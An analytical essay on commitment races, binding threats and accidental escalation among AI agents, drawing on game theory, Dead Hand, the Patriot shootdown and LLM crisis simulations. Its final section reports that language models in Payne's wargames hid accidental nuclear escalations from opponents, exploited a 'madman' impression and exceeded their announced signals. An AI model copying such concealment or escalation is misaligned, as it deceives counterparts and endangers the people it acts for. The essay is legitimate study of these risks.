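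In the theory, a member that helps gets the value of upholding the alliance's rules and bears a share of the cost, which shrinks as more members help. A member that stays out keeps the benefits of avoiding a confrontation but suffers more embarrassment the more others help. Take an alliance of ten in which upholding the rules is worth 2 to a member, the total cost is 6, avoiding a confrontation is worth 1, and the embarrassment is 0.1 for each member that helps. If three others help, helping is worth 2 − 6/4 = 0.5 and staying out is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If four others help, helping is worth 2 − 6/5 = 0.8 and staying out is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each member therefore prefers to wait until at least four others help, and then prefers to join them.

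Adl and Williams had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds, and in every round each player chose one of eight actions. The researchers counted four of these as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance. They report 3,604 completed games and tested five predictions:

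| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The language of the prompt changes a model's choices | No reliable test |
| Chinese and Western models weigh power differently | Supported, with a modest difference |
| Presenting an American takeover as a real possibility raises escalation | Rose from 10.7% to 28.6% of actions |
| Stressing international law and self-determination lowers it | 10.9%, compared with 28.6% under the takeover framing |
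| Casting Russia as a spoiler raises it | Fell from 22.2% to 16.1% |

The language prediction went untested because none of the Danish or Chinese games could be confirmed to contain real calls to the models. The researchers classify only 2,185 of the 3,615 game files, which include some reruns, as containing real calls. A stand-in program seems to have produced most of the others. The English sample behind the percentages in the table includes 317 of these stand-in games and 70 whose status is uncertain, so the exact figures may be somewhat unreliable.

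The Russian result contradicts the theory's simple prediction that a spoiler would weaken the coalition and cause more escalation. Adl and Williams suggest that an openly hostile Russia may have led the other players to coordinate on restraint. They still consider the tipping-point mechanism supported, partly because games that opened with military posturing tended to escalate further, while games that opened with offers tended to stay cooperative. This is weak evidence, since the same prompt could have caused both the opening move and the later ones. A single agent also played all of NATO, so the simulation could not show individual members waiting until enough others had joined, which is the behaviour the tipping point describes.

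No pledge bound any of these agents, and each could change course in every round. A binding pledge would stop members from waiting to see who else joins, because a bound member acts however many others do. But that waiting can also keep a mistaken alarm from spreading. In other simulations, wars between language-model agents became more common when researchers added players, and some of Kenneth Payne's simulated crises involve alliances. But to measure what pledges add, researchers would need to run the same accident with and without them, using software to carry out the pledges. Hammond and colleagues called in 2025 for early demonstrations of the risks from agents with commitment powers, and a network of six agents would be enough to start with.

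## Why might agents hurry to commit, and what if their commitments clash?

In many disputes the side that visibly binds itself first gets its way, so agents have a reason to commit early. If both bind themselves before either has seen the other's commitment, neither can back down, and both may get the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Clashing commitments can therefore start a conflict, unlike mutual-defence pledges, which spread one that has already begun.

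### The advantage of going first

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather reverse than crash, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious reason to give way. Schelling answers that a driver wins by giving up the ability to reverse, because the other must then reverse to avoid a crash. This is the game of Chicken, in which locking the steering wheel works for the same reason.

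In another of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A smart contract holding the $5,000 would prevent this, as long as its code allowed no cancellation.

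Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the two sides bargain by post, and a letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale.

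Being out of reach can help a negotiator, since a letter can't deter somebody who won't receive it. One way to do this is to bargain through an agent. If the agent can't change its instructions and nobody can contact the principal before the deadline, the other side has no one to persuade. A firm could do the same by deploying a purchasing agent that publishes its terms and ignores all replies. If two firms negotiating with each other both do this, they are in the same position as the two letter writers.

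### How a commitment race works

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could be drawn into a race to commit. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, for example whether somebody created them by making a threat. The argument has six steps:

1. Faced with a credible threat, the agent gives in if that is cheaper, unless giving in would invite too many further threats.
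2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. An agent that has committed can therefore steer one that hasn't.
4. Each agent wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, because once it has learned of it, it will adapt.
5. An agent that commits early knows little about the other agent, or about which terms would suit them both.
6. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may choose incompatible terms, and then neither can give way.

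"Early" here refers to how little an agent has learned when it commits, not to the date. If B commits in January and A hasn't heard about it by March, A can still commit in March, and both will be bound when they meet in April. An agent can also lose its advantage by thinking. If A works out what B has probably done, it may find that yielding is now its best reply, even though B never sent a message.

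Commitments can clash even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. Suppose A and B have to share 100 hours of computing time. A could use all of it, B could use at most 50 hours, and every usable hour is worth the same. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, gives A about 67 hours and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will see the other as a bully and attack.

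Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make such commitments more easily than people do, because changing a system's code is enough to bind it. By contrast, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she could not bind herself to carry it out.

An important limit of the argument is that few people choose only by consequences. People often reject insulting offers at their own expense, and language models trained on human writing may do the same. Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big.

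### Cheap crashes happen more often

The payoffs in Chicken show how often unseen commitments would clash. Suppose each driver can secretly lock the wheel before the start. After both have chosen, each sees what the other did, and a driver who hasn't locked the wheel swerves. As before, a driver gets 1 for winning, −1 for giving way, 0 if both swerve and −10 for a crash.

Let *p* be the probability that B locks. A gets −*p* on average by staying free and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* by locking. These payoffs are equal when *p* is one tenth. A would do better by always locking if *p* were lower, and by never locking if it were higher. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each therefore locks one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred.

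If a crash costs 2 instead of 10, locking is worth (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, which equals −*p* when *p* is one half. Each driver now locks half the time, and they crash one time in four. For any crash cost *c* above 1, each locks with probability 1/*c*:

| Cost of a crash to each driver | How often each locks | How often they crash | Average loss per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.01 |
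| 10 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 4 | 0.5 |

Milder crashes leave both drivers worse off, because the drivers take so many more risks. Their behavior depends on how bad a crash is compared with the prize for winning, so shrinking every payoff by the same factor would not change it. But disputes in which a clash would be only a nuisance can produce many clashes. Two firms whose agents had 1,000 disputes a year like the one in the last row would have about 250 clashes. Each would do the two firms little harm, but any of them could trigger a partner's pledge.

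A designer who only makes clashes less harmful may make them more frequent, because agents then have less reason to avoid them. Safe Pareto improvements are changes meant to leave every principal at least as well off as before. To avoid encouraging clashes, agents bargain as if a clash would be as harmful as it was before the change.

The game also has two equilibria without crashes, in which one driver always locks and the other never does. But to reach either one, the drivers would have to agree on who gets the right of way, which is what they are fighting about.

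The calculation assumes that both drivers know how much they would lose in a crash. If both believe they would lose 2 when they would actually lose 10, they lock half the time and lose 2.5 each on average, 25 times as much as drivers who know the true figure. An agent that commits before it has studied the stakes could easily make this mistake. It could also overestimate the loss and be too cautious, which would lead to fewer clashes.

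### What the bargaining models assume

Unlike the drivers, bargainers can choose how much to demand, and their commitments may not hold. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models both features. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or gives in. There is usually an equilibrium in which the two always agree if large losses are likely, but every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if large losses are sufficiently unlikely.

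This seems backwards, since one would expect weak commitments to be the safer kind. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, gives a simpler version that helps explain it. Suppose two agents have 100 points to divide and each plans to demand 50. If the demands turn out to be incompatible, each agent has a 20% chance of being stuck, meaning that it can't afford to back down. Otherwise it is free to concede at no cost. A considers demanding 60 instead:

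| Situation | Probability | A's points |
|---|---|---|
| A is stuck, B is free | 16% | 60 |
| A is free, B is stuck | 16% | 50 |
| Both are free and split the disputed 10 | 64% | 55 |
| Both are stuck | 4% | 0 |

A averages 52.8 points, so it benefits from making the higher demand, and B has the same incentive. If both demand 60, they are in equilibrium, but they average only 48 points each and fail to agree 4% of the time.

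If each agent instead had a 60% chance of being stuck, both would be stuck 36% of the time, and A's average from demanding 60 would fall to 35.2. Dutta proves that in this version some risk of disagreement is unavoidable whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half. When commitments are weak, both sides are tempted to risk a high demand, though the resulting clashes are also rare. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that outcomes approach a general form of the Nash bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit approaches zero.

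*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reached a harsher result. In its model, attempting to commit slightly lowers an agent's payoff, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. If *q* is below 1, repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies leaves only one outcome, in which both agents claim everything and clash with probability *q*². If commitments held 90% of the time, they would clash 81% of the time. An agent whose opponent claims everything gets nothing by conceding, so it may as well claim everything too, in case the opponent's attempt fails. If commitments never fail, either agent may take everything, or both may run a high risk of conflict.

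This reasoning depends on a clash being no worse than giving in. In Chicken, a crash is ten times as bad as swerving, which gives an agent a reason to hold back from committing.

Dutta objects to the fixed success rate. When an attempt fails in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the agent has to back down, but a real agent that found itself free could still hold out, especially if it saw that the other side was free too. Demanding more can also backfire, because the less B would get by conceding to A, the more likely B is to stand firm. Dutta finds no disagreement in equilibrium when the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, is the same for both sides, and both have a nearly exact estimate of it before they decide.

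*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the idea to bargaining over many rounds, where the penalty for backing down rises with the amount conceded. The two sides agree at once if they would always renegotiate a plan that was bad for both. Otherwise, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. This model may not fit software well, because a hard commitment rules out backing down altogether, whatever the other side demands.

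How long commitments last also affects how quickly the two sides agree. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, commitments expire after each round, as when a negotiator returns to the principal for new instructions, and the two sides agree immediately. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments last longer and lapse at random, which leads to a war of attrition where each side waits for the other's commitment to lapse. For more than two parties, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that bargaining under a unanimity rule always has an inefficient equilibrium, while under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave a stubborn party out.

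Most of these clashes arise because the two sides commit without seeing each other's choice. Letting one side see the other's commitment before making its own would prevent those clashes, but it would also bring back the race to commit first.

People handle simultaneous commitments better than the more pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the other person got nothing. In one version, both could first commit simultaneously to a minimum share. Most chose about half, and in the late rounds they lost almost no money to failed deals. Without commitments, rejections remained common even in the late rounds. However, an equal split was an obvious choice for these pairs, while the agents sharing computing time had two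 reasonable answers, neither of them obvious.

### Would more capable agents avoid the race?

One argument for optimism is that agents don't need to hurry to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent comes under pressure only when it learns what the other has committed to. Until it looks at the other's commitments, it can think as long as it likes.

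The post also proposes measured punishment. In its example, two agents each commit to claiming 51% of a pie and destroying anything the other takes above 49%. Each also destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Without this extra punishment, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, hoping to meet one that gives in. Because the two 51% claims overlap only slightly, each agent ends up with 47%, and together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The losses grow quickly with the overlap, though. If each claimed 60% and left 40% for the other, the same rule would leave each with only 20%.

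Four days after posting, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to anyone who became immovable before learning about the exception. The agent may see no downside in this, since the exception gives no one who knows about it a reason to become immovable. But if agents add it, those who bind themselves early, before learning about it, win again, so agents again have a reason to rush. The author still thinks that measured punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

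An agent could also refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose a fair split of 10 points is 5 each and the other side insists on 6. If the agent accepts only 80% of the time, the demand earns 4.8 on average, less than the 5 from a fair offer. This deters anyone who learns of the policy before making a demand. If the other side has already bound itself to demand 6, the policy comes too late to deter it, and both get nothing one time in five.

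Other optimists appeal to updateless decision theory. An ordinary agent learns about its situation and then picks the best action. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs and follows it even when doing so turns out to hurt it. If locking the wheel yesterday would have been wise, the agent drives today as if it had locked it. It therefore doesn't need to rush to find a commitment device.

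In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) doubts that a fully satisfactory version of this theory exists, that superintelligences would automatically adopt it, or that it would improve bargaining very much. The game of Chicken shows one difficulty. Suppose an updateless driver believes that 95% of other drivers will read its policy in advance and lock their wheels if it would swerve, while the other 5% are locked whatever it does. A policy of yielding to locked drivers earns −1 every time. A policy of never yielding earns 1 against the 95% and −10 against the 5%, which averages 0.45, so the driver chooses never to yield. When two drivers with these beliefs meet, they crash, because each is the kind of driver the other thought it had only a 5% chance of meeting. Reading the other's policy at the last moment doesn't prevent the crash, because each has chosen a policy that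 ignores what it reads.

An updateless policy can still include conditions, so it needn't overlook obvious contingencies. But DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that agents would still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, which can lead to incompatible demands. Finding a deal that beats conflict is also a different problem from choosing among several such deals, so agents that easily cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma may each insist on a different split of the gains. And the risk of conflict may be worth taking, as it was for the agent that demanded 60 points, even if everyone regrets the conflict afterwards.

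Greater intelligence may not help much if both sides have it, just as a stronger chess program is no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Agents or their developers may also make the important commitments before they are able to make them well. For example, a company could build a crude bargaining rule into an early system, and a more capable successor might be stuck with a rule it would never have chosen.

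DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to overconfident arguments for that conclusion. The optimistic case seems strongest for agents that have plenty of time to think and an obvious fair split. Purchasing agents deployed by competing firms may have neither.

### Hasty rules and accidents

The drivers' wish for the right of way is enough to explain their crash, even without an accident. But a race to commit also affects which commitments are in force when an accident does happen.

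Exceptions take time to write and can weaken a threat. In the purchasing case, a 24-hour grace period for late payments would have prevented the conflict over the misdated payment, but it would also have let every customer pay the supplier a day late. If the supplier expects its customers to bind themselves soon, it has a reason to leave out the grace period and publish the rule at once.

Skipping the tests has a similar effect. If the supplier receives 2,000 payments a year and its log misdates one in 1,000, an untested rule will stop deliveries by mistake about twice a year. If a month of testing would have caught nine in ten of these errors, skipping it adds almost two false alarms a year for as long as the rule stays in force. If the retailer has rushed too, its rule will respond to each one just as readily.

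Conditional commitments can also be incompatible for a long time without anybody noticing, whereas two drivers with locked wheels find out within seconds. The supplier's rule and the retailer's rule conflicted from the day the firms adopted them, but neither was triggered while payments seemed to arrive on time. The firms could have traded happily for years, placing larger orders and deposits as they came to trust each other, until a wrong date put all of it at risk.

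## Why are the most credible commitments the hardest to stop?

A threat is more credible if its maker can't withdraw it, but then the maker also can't stop it after a false alarm. In the purchasing case, a night clerk with the power to restart deliveries could have spotted the time-zone error and saved both firms a year's business. But customers who knew about the clerk would also know they could plead with someone when a payment really was late.

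### Attacks deterred and conflicts started

Leaving aside attacks that happen anyway, a principal can judge a threat by comparing the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. The harm prevented is the number of deliberate attacks it deters times the harm each would have done. The harm caused is the number of false triggers times the harm from the conflict that each one starts.

Suppose the supplier's rule deters ten deliberate late payments a year, which would have cost 6,000 euros each. A faulty log also triggers the rule twice a year, and each of these conflicts costs 50,000 euros. The rule therefore saves 60,000 euros a year but loses 100,000. Now suppose a clerk can cancel the stoppage and catches four in five false triggers, which cuts the loss to 20,000 euros. Some customers expect to persuade the clerk to cancel, so the rule deters only seven late payments and saves 42,000 euros.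 The rule is less credible, but the supplier now gains 22,000 euros a year from it instead of losing 40,000.

As in Chicken, a threat can work without being certain. If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 from retaliation, a retaliation probability above 25% is enough to deter it. The defender could cancel almost three retaliations in four at random, without checking whether the alarm was real, and would avoid the same share of accidental conflicts. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". But if the attacker would gain 30, the probability has to be above 75%, so the defender could cancel fewer than one in four.

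A person with the power to cancel retaliation probably won't use it at random. Once a real attack has happened, retaliation can't undo the harm and may provoke more, so the person has a reason to cancel every time. An attacker who expects this won't be deterred by the threat.

### False alarms among fifty agents

An agent with a 0.1% daily chance of a false trigger will have one about every three years on average. A principal who tests it for 90 days has a 91% chance of seeing none. But if 50 such agents work in the same network and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 5% in a day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 78% over 30 days (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰).

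| | Chance of a false trigger in one day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1% | 3% |
| 50 agents with independent errors | 5% | 78% |
| The same 50, if people cancel nine in ten false triggers | 0.5% | 14% |
| 50 agents that all rely on one faulty source | 0.1% | 3%, but all 50 respond at once |

To keep the 30-day figure below 5% without anyone cancelling, each agent could trigger falsely only about once in 80 years. No principal could confirm a rate that low by testing one agent for a few months. The figures also assume one daily chance of error per agent. If each agent had a separate rule for each of the other 49, and every rule had a 0.1% daily chance of triggering falsely, the network would have at least one false trigger on 91% of days.

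Successful deterrence makes a larger share of the triggers false. The 50 independent agents have about 18 false triggers a year. If each agent also suffers a real attack once in 20 years, the network has 2.5 real attacks a year, and 88% of its triggers are false. If the threats then deter four in five of those attacks, the share rises to 97%, so any given retaliation is probably a response to an accident. The threats may still be worth having, because this count leaves out the attacks they deter.

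### How automatic was Dead Hand?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, is the usual example of a threat that nobody could call off. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe it as only semi-autonomous. As they tell it, the system worked in four steps:

1. Somebody had to activate it.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
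3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

On this account, a false trigger would have required several failures at once, and an official would still have made the final decision. In other descriptions, the system sends launch orders itself, so it is uncertain how much depended on the official.

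Moscow also kept the system secret from the West during the Cold War, which would make little sense if its main purpose was to make a threat credible. It may have served to reassure Soviet leaders. Leaders who fear that a first strike will destroy their ability to respond have a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If they trust the system to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether any warheads land. A commitment that is harder to stop could therefore prevent some accidental wars, because the system responds to explosions, which are much more difficult to misread than radar signals.

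Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related argument in War on the Rocks, calling for an American dead hand to deter nuclear attacks. They argued that faster weapons leave leaders less time to respond, and that an automatic system would help guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that such a system could malfunction, be hacked or make errors too fast for anyone to correct. They add that a machine-learning system could make mistakes that a rule-based system like Dead Hand would be less likely to make, partly because there is so little data on nuclear war for training.

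### Do automated threats persuade people?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike on NATO if it used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

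| Participants | Did automation make a nuclear strike seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Did it reduce support for intervening? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 points |

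In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was ordinary. Even so, between 42% and 47% of participants supported intervening. The second experiment removed a statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override.

The members of Parliament are the most puzzling group, because automation made them less willing to intervene without making them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less sure of their estimates or found it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

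In the first experiment, automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed out. This weakens the case that automation improved the threat. A threat deters by making an action more dangerous than doing nothing, and here the perceived danger rose by about the same amount whether or not NATO stayed out. Participants who cared only about the chance of a nuclear strike had no more reason to stay out than before. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself lead the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would get the system switched off, but not if Russia would leave it running.

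In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. *Delegating Destruction* is probably the most direct evidence so far that people find automated threats more credible. But none of the experiments compared an automatic system that Putin could cancel with one that he couldn't, so they don't show how much of the effect came from giving up control.

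### Can a person stop a false alarm?

The best-known example of a person rejecting a false warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983. The satellite early-warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. They might have rejected the warning too, so nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a war. But an automatic rule tied to the same system would have treated the warning as real.

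Critics reply that people often defer to machines. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The operators could have held their fire. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet because its flight path was changing.

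The Patriot case shows that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the time and information to decide whether to use it. This is evidence about supervision, not commitment devices, because the battery was defending itself and had made no pledge. The case also can't show how often people defer to computers, since correct overrides are seldom reported.

Operators may also defer more to a system that is nearly always right, because they have little reason to question it. In the network of 50 agents, where at least 88% of triggers are false, they might instead learn to cancel everything, and an attacker who knew this could strike without much fear. For a human check to preserve both safety and deterrence, the operator has to be much more likely to cancel a false alarm than a real one. An operator who sees only the same faulty log as the agent can't do this reliably.

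### When machines act too fast to recall

Speed can make a decision irrevocable in practice even if its maker is free to change it, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it could sell faster as volume rose. The contracts lost 5.1% of their value in about 13 minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices recovered over the next 23 minutes.

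Many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual trades and concluded that these firms didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the final version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues were more cautious about cause and effect, and found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change significantly as prices fell. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 as prices fell significantly further.

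No firm had threatened another, but many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, the closest parallel to commitments in the crash. These are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. An investor can normally cancel such an order, but few could have done so in those minutes. Falling prices triggered the orders, and the resulting sales pushed some prices down further. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started.

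The exchanges later cancelled those trades, giving investors a second chance they would not have had if the trades had been final, as smart contract payments usually are.

### What governments have promised

The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

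Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary made the same point.

A government can easily withdraw a promise to keep a person in control, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the government was keeping it. Keeping the promise also means giving up whatever credibility automation would add, so a government may be most tempted to break it during a crisis.

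In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) doesn't mention human control of weapons. The incident channel could still help with false alarms by letting a government explain an error before the other side responded, but only if that response wasn't automatic.

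President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

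Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second, narrower version would probably allow a missile battery to fire at a single aircraft without any human decision. Even the first might allow what happened in 2003, because the Patriot's operators were involved in the decision to fire.

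## Do language models escalate after accidents in simulated crises?

Language models escalate readily in many simulated crises. In the most detailed simulation so far, accidents twice pushed a model into a full nuclear war it had stopped short of choosing. It is less clear whether an accident makes models more aggressive afterwards, because nobody replayed those crises without the accidents. The models could also change course every turn, so their behaviour reflects their inclinations rather than the effect of commitment devices.

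### A nuclear crisis with hidden accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces a signal and then chooses an action, which doesn't have to match the signal. Its 30 options range from complete surrender to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital, with sanctions and conventional attacks in between. Payne scores the options from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only the descriptions. Both sides move at the same time. The side that takes the more escalatory action usually gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

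An accident can replace any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling with one that is one to three steps higher. The probability is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. The side that had the accident learns that the action was unintended, but its opponent sees only the action.

In the purchasing case, neither firm knew about the time-zone error when the trouble started. Here, one side knows about the accident at once but can't explain it immediately. If A has an accident in turn 6, it can say so in its turn 7 signal, but B doesn't see that signal until turn 8, so B has to choose its first response without an explanation.

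### What the models did with their accidents

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. Payne prompted the affected models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and some looked for ways to benefit. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "'madman' window", since the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression of unpredictability to keep its territorial gains.

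Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. Payne attributes this to a well-known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. That may be a little harsh, because the models often did exceed their signals on purpose. 60% of Claude's high-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Suppose an opponent deliberately exceeds its signal 60% of the time and has an accident in 10% of the remaining cases. Only one excess in 16 is then purely accidental, so assuming that an excess is deliberate is nearly always correct. Admitting to an accident might not have helped much either, since a deliberate attacker could also claim to have had one.

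Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below full war. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Any accident turns a final warning into full war, so that choice carried a 5% to 15% risk of full war. If accidents of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the tactical strikes carried a risk of about 2% to 5%. GPT-5.2 had escalated both crises on purpose, but planning to stop just short of full war left little room for error.

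These two cases show that an accident can make a single move much worse, but not how accidents affect the rest of a crisis. Comparing games with and without accidents wouldn't settle that. Only three games had no accident, and accidents can only happen on nuclear-level moves, so more aggressive games tend to have more of them anyway. A better test would restart the games from each of the 46 turns where an accident happened, with and without the accident, and repeat each version many times. The same restarts could compare players that are free to depart from their announced threats with players that software holds to them.

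### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"). Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these threats and after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, the rate is 18% in Payne's text but 14% (four of 28) in the detailed table. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, but without a comparable figure for milder moves, it is hard to tell whether the threats had any effect.

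No signal was binding. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the conditional threats and Claude issued 34. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to nuclear use with "appropriate measures". Claude had just used a nuclear weapon and GPT-5.2 was still only signalling, so Claude concluded that the threat was hollow. A smart contract couldn't have enforced this threat, because "appropriate measures" doesn't specify a response.

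In another game, Claude made a more precise promise to Gemini: it would respond immediately and overwhelmingly to any nuclear launch against Claude's territory or strategic forces. Gemini might have taken that promise more seriously if software had enforced it. But an accident can raise a nuclear threat by one step to a limited nuclear strike, and the software would then have retaliated against a launch Gemini never chose.

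According to Payne, high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. The evidence is one game in which two copies of Claude, each rated highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, yet they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcomes may have differed because the models were credible about different things, as GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. The games also used different scenarios, so credibility may not explain the difference at all.

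One scenario concerned alliances. Payne told each leader that three allies were watching and would reconsider their security ties if it backed down. The allies never act in the game, so the scenario tests the pressure to look reliable and can't show how a defence pledge would spread a war. Outcomes varied widely with the players:

| Players in the alliance scenario | Most escalatory action | Length |
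|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to strike major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a homeland military base | 19 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling | 40 turns |

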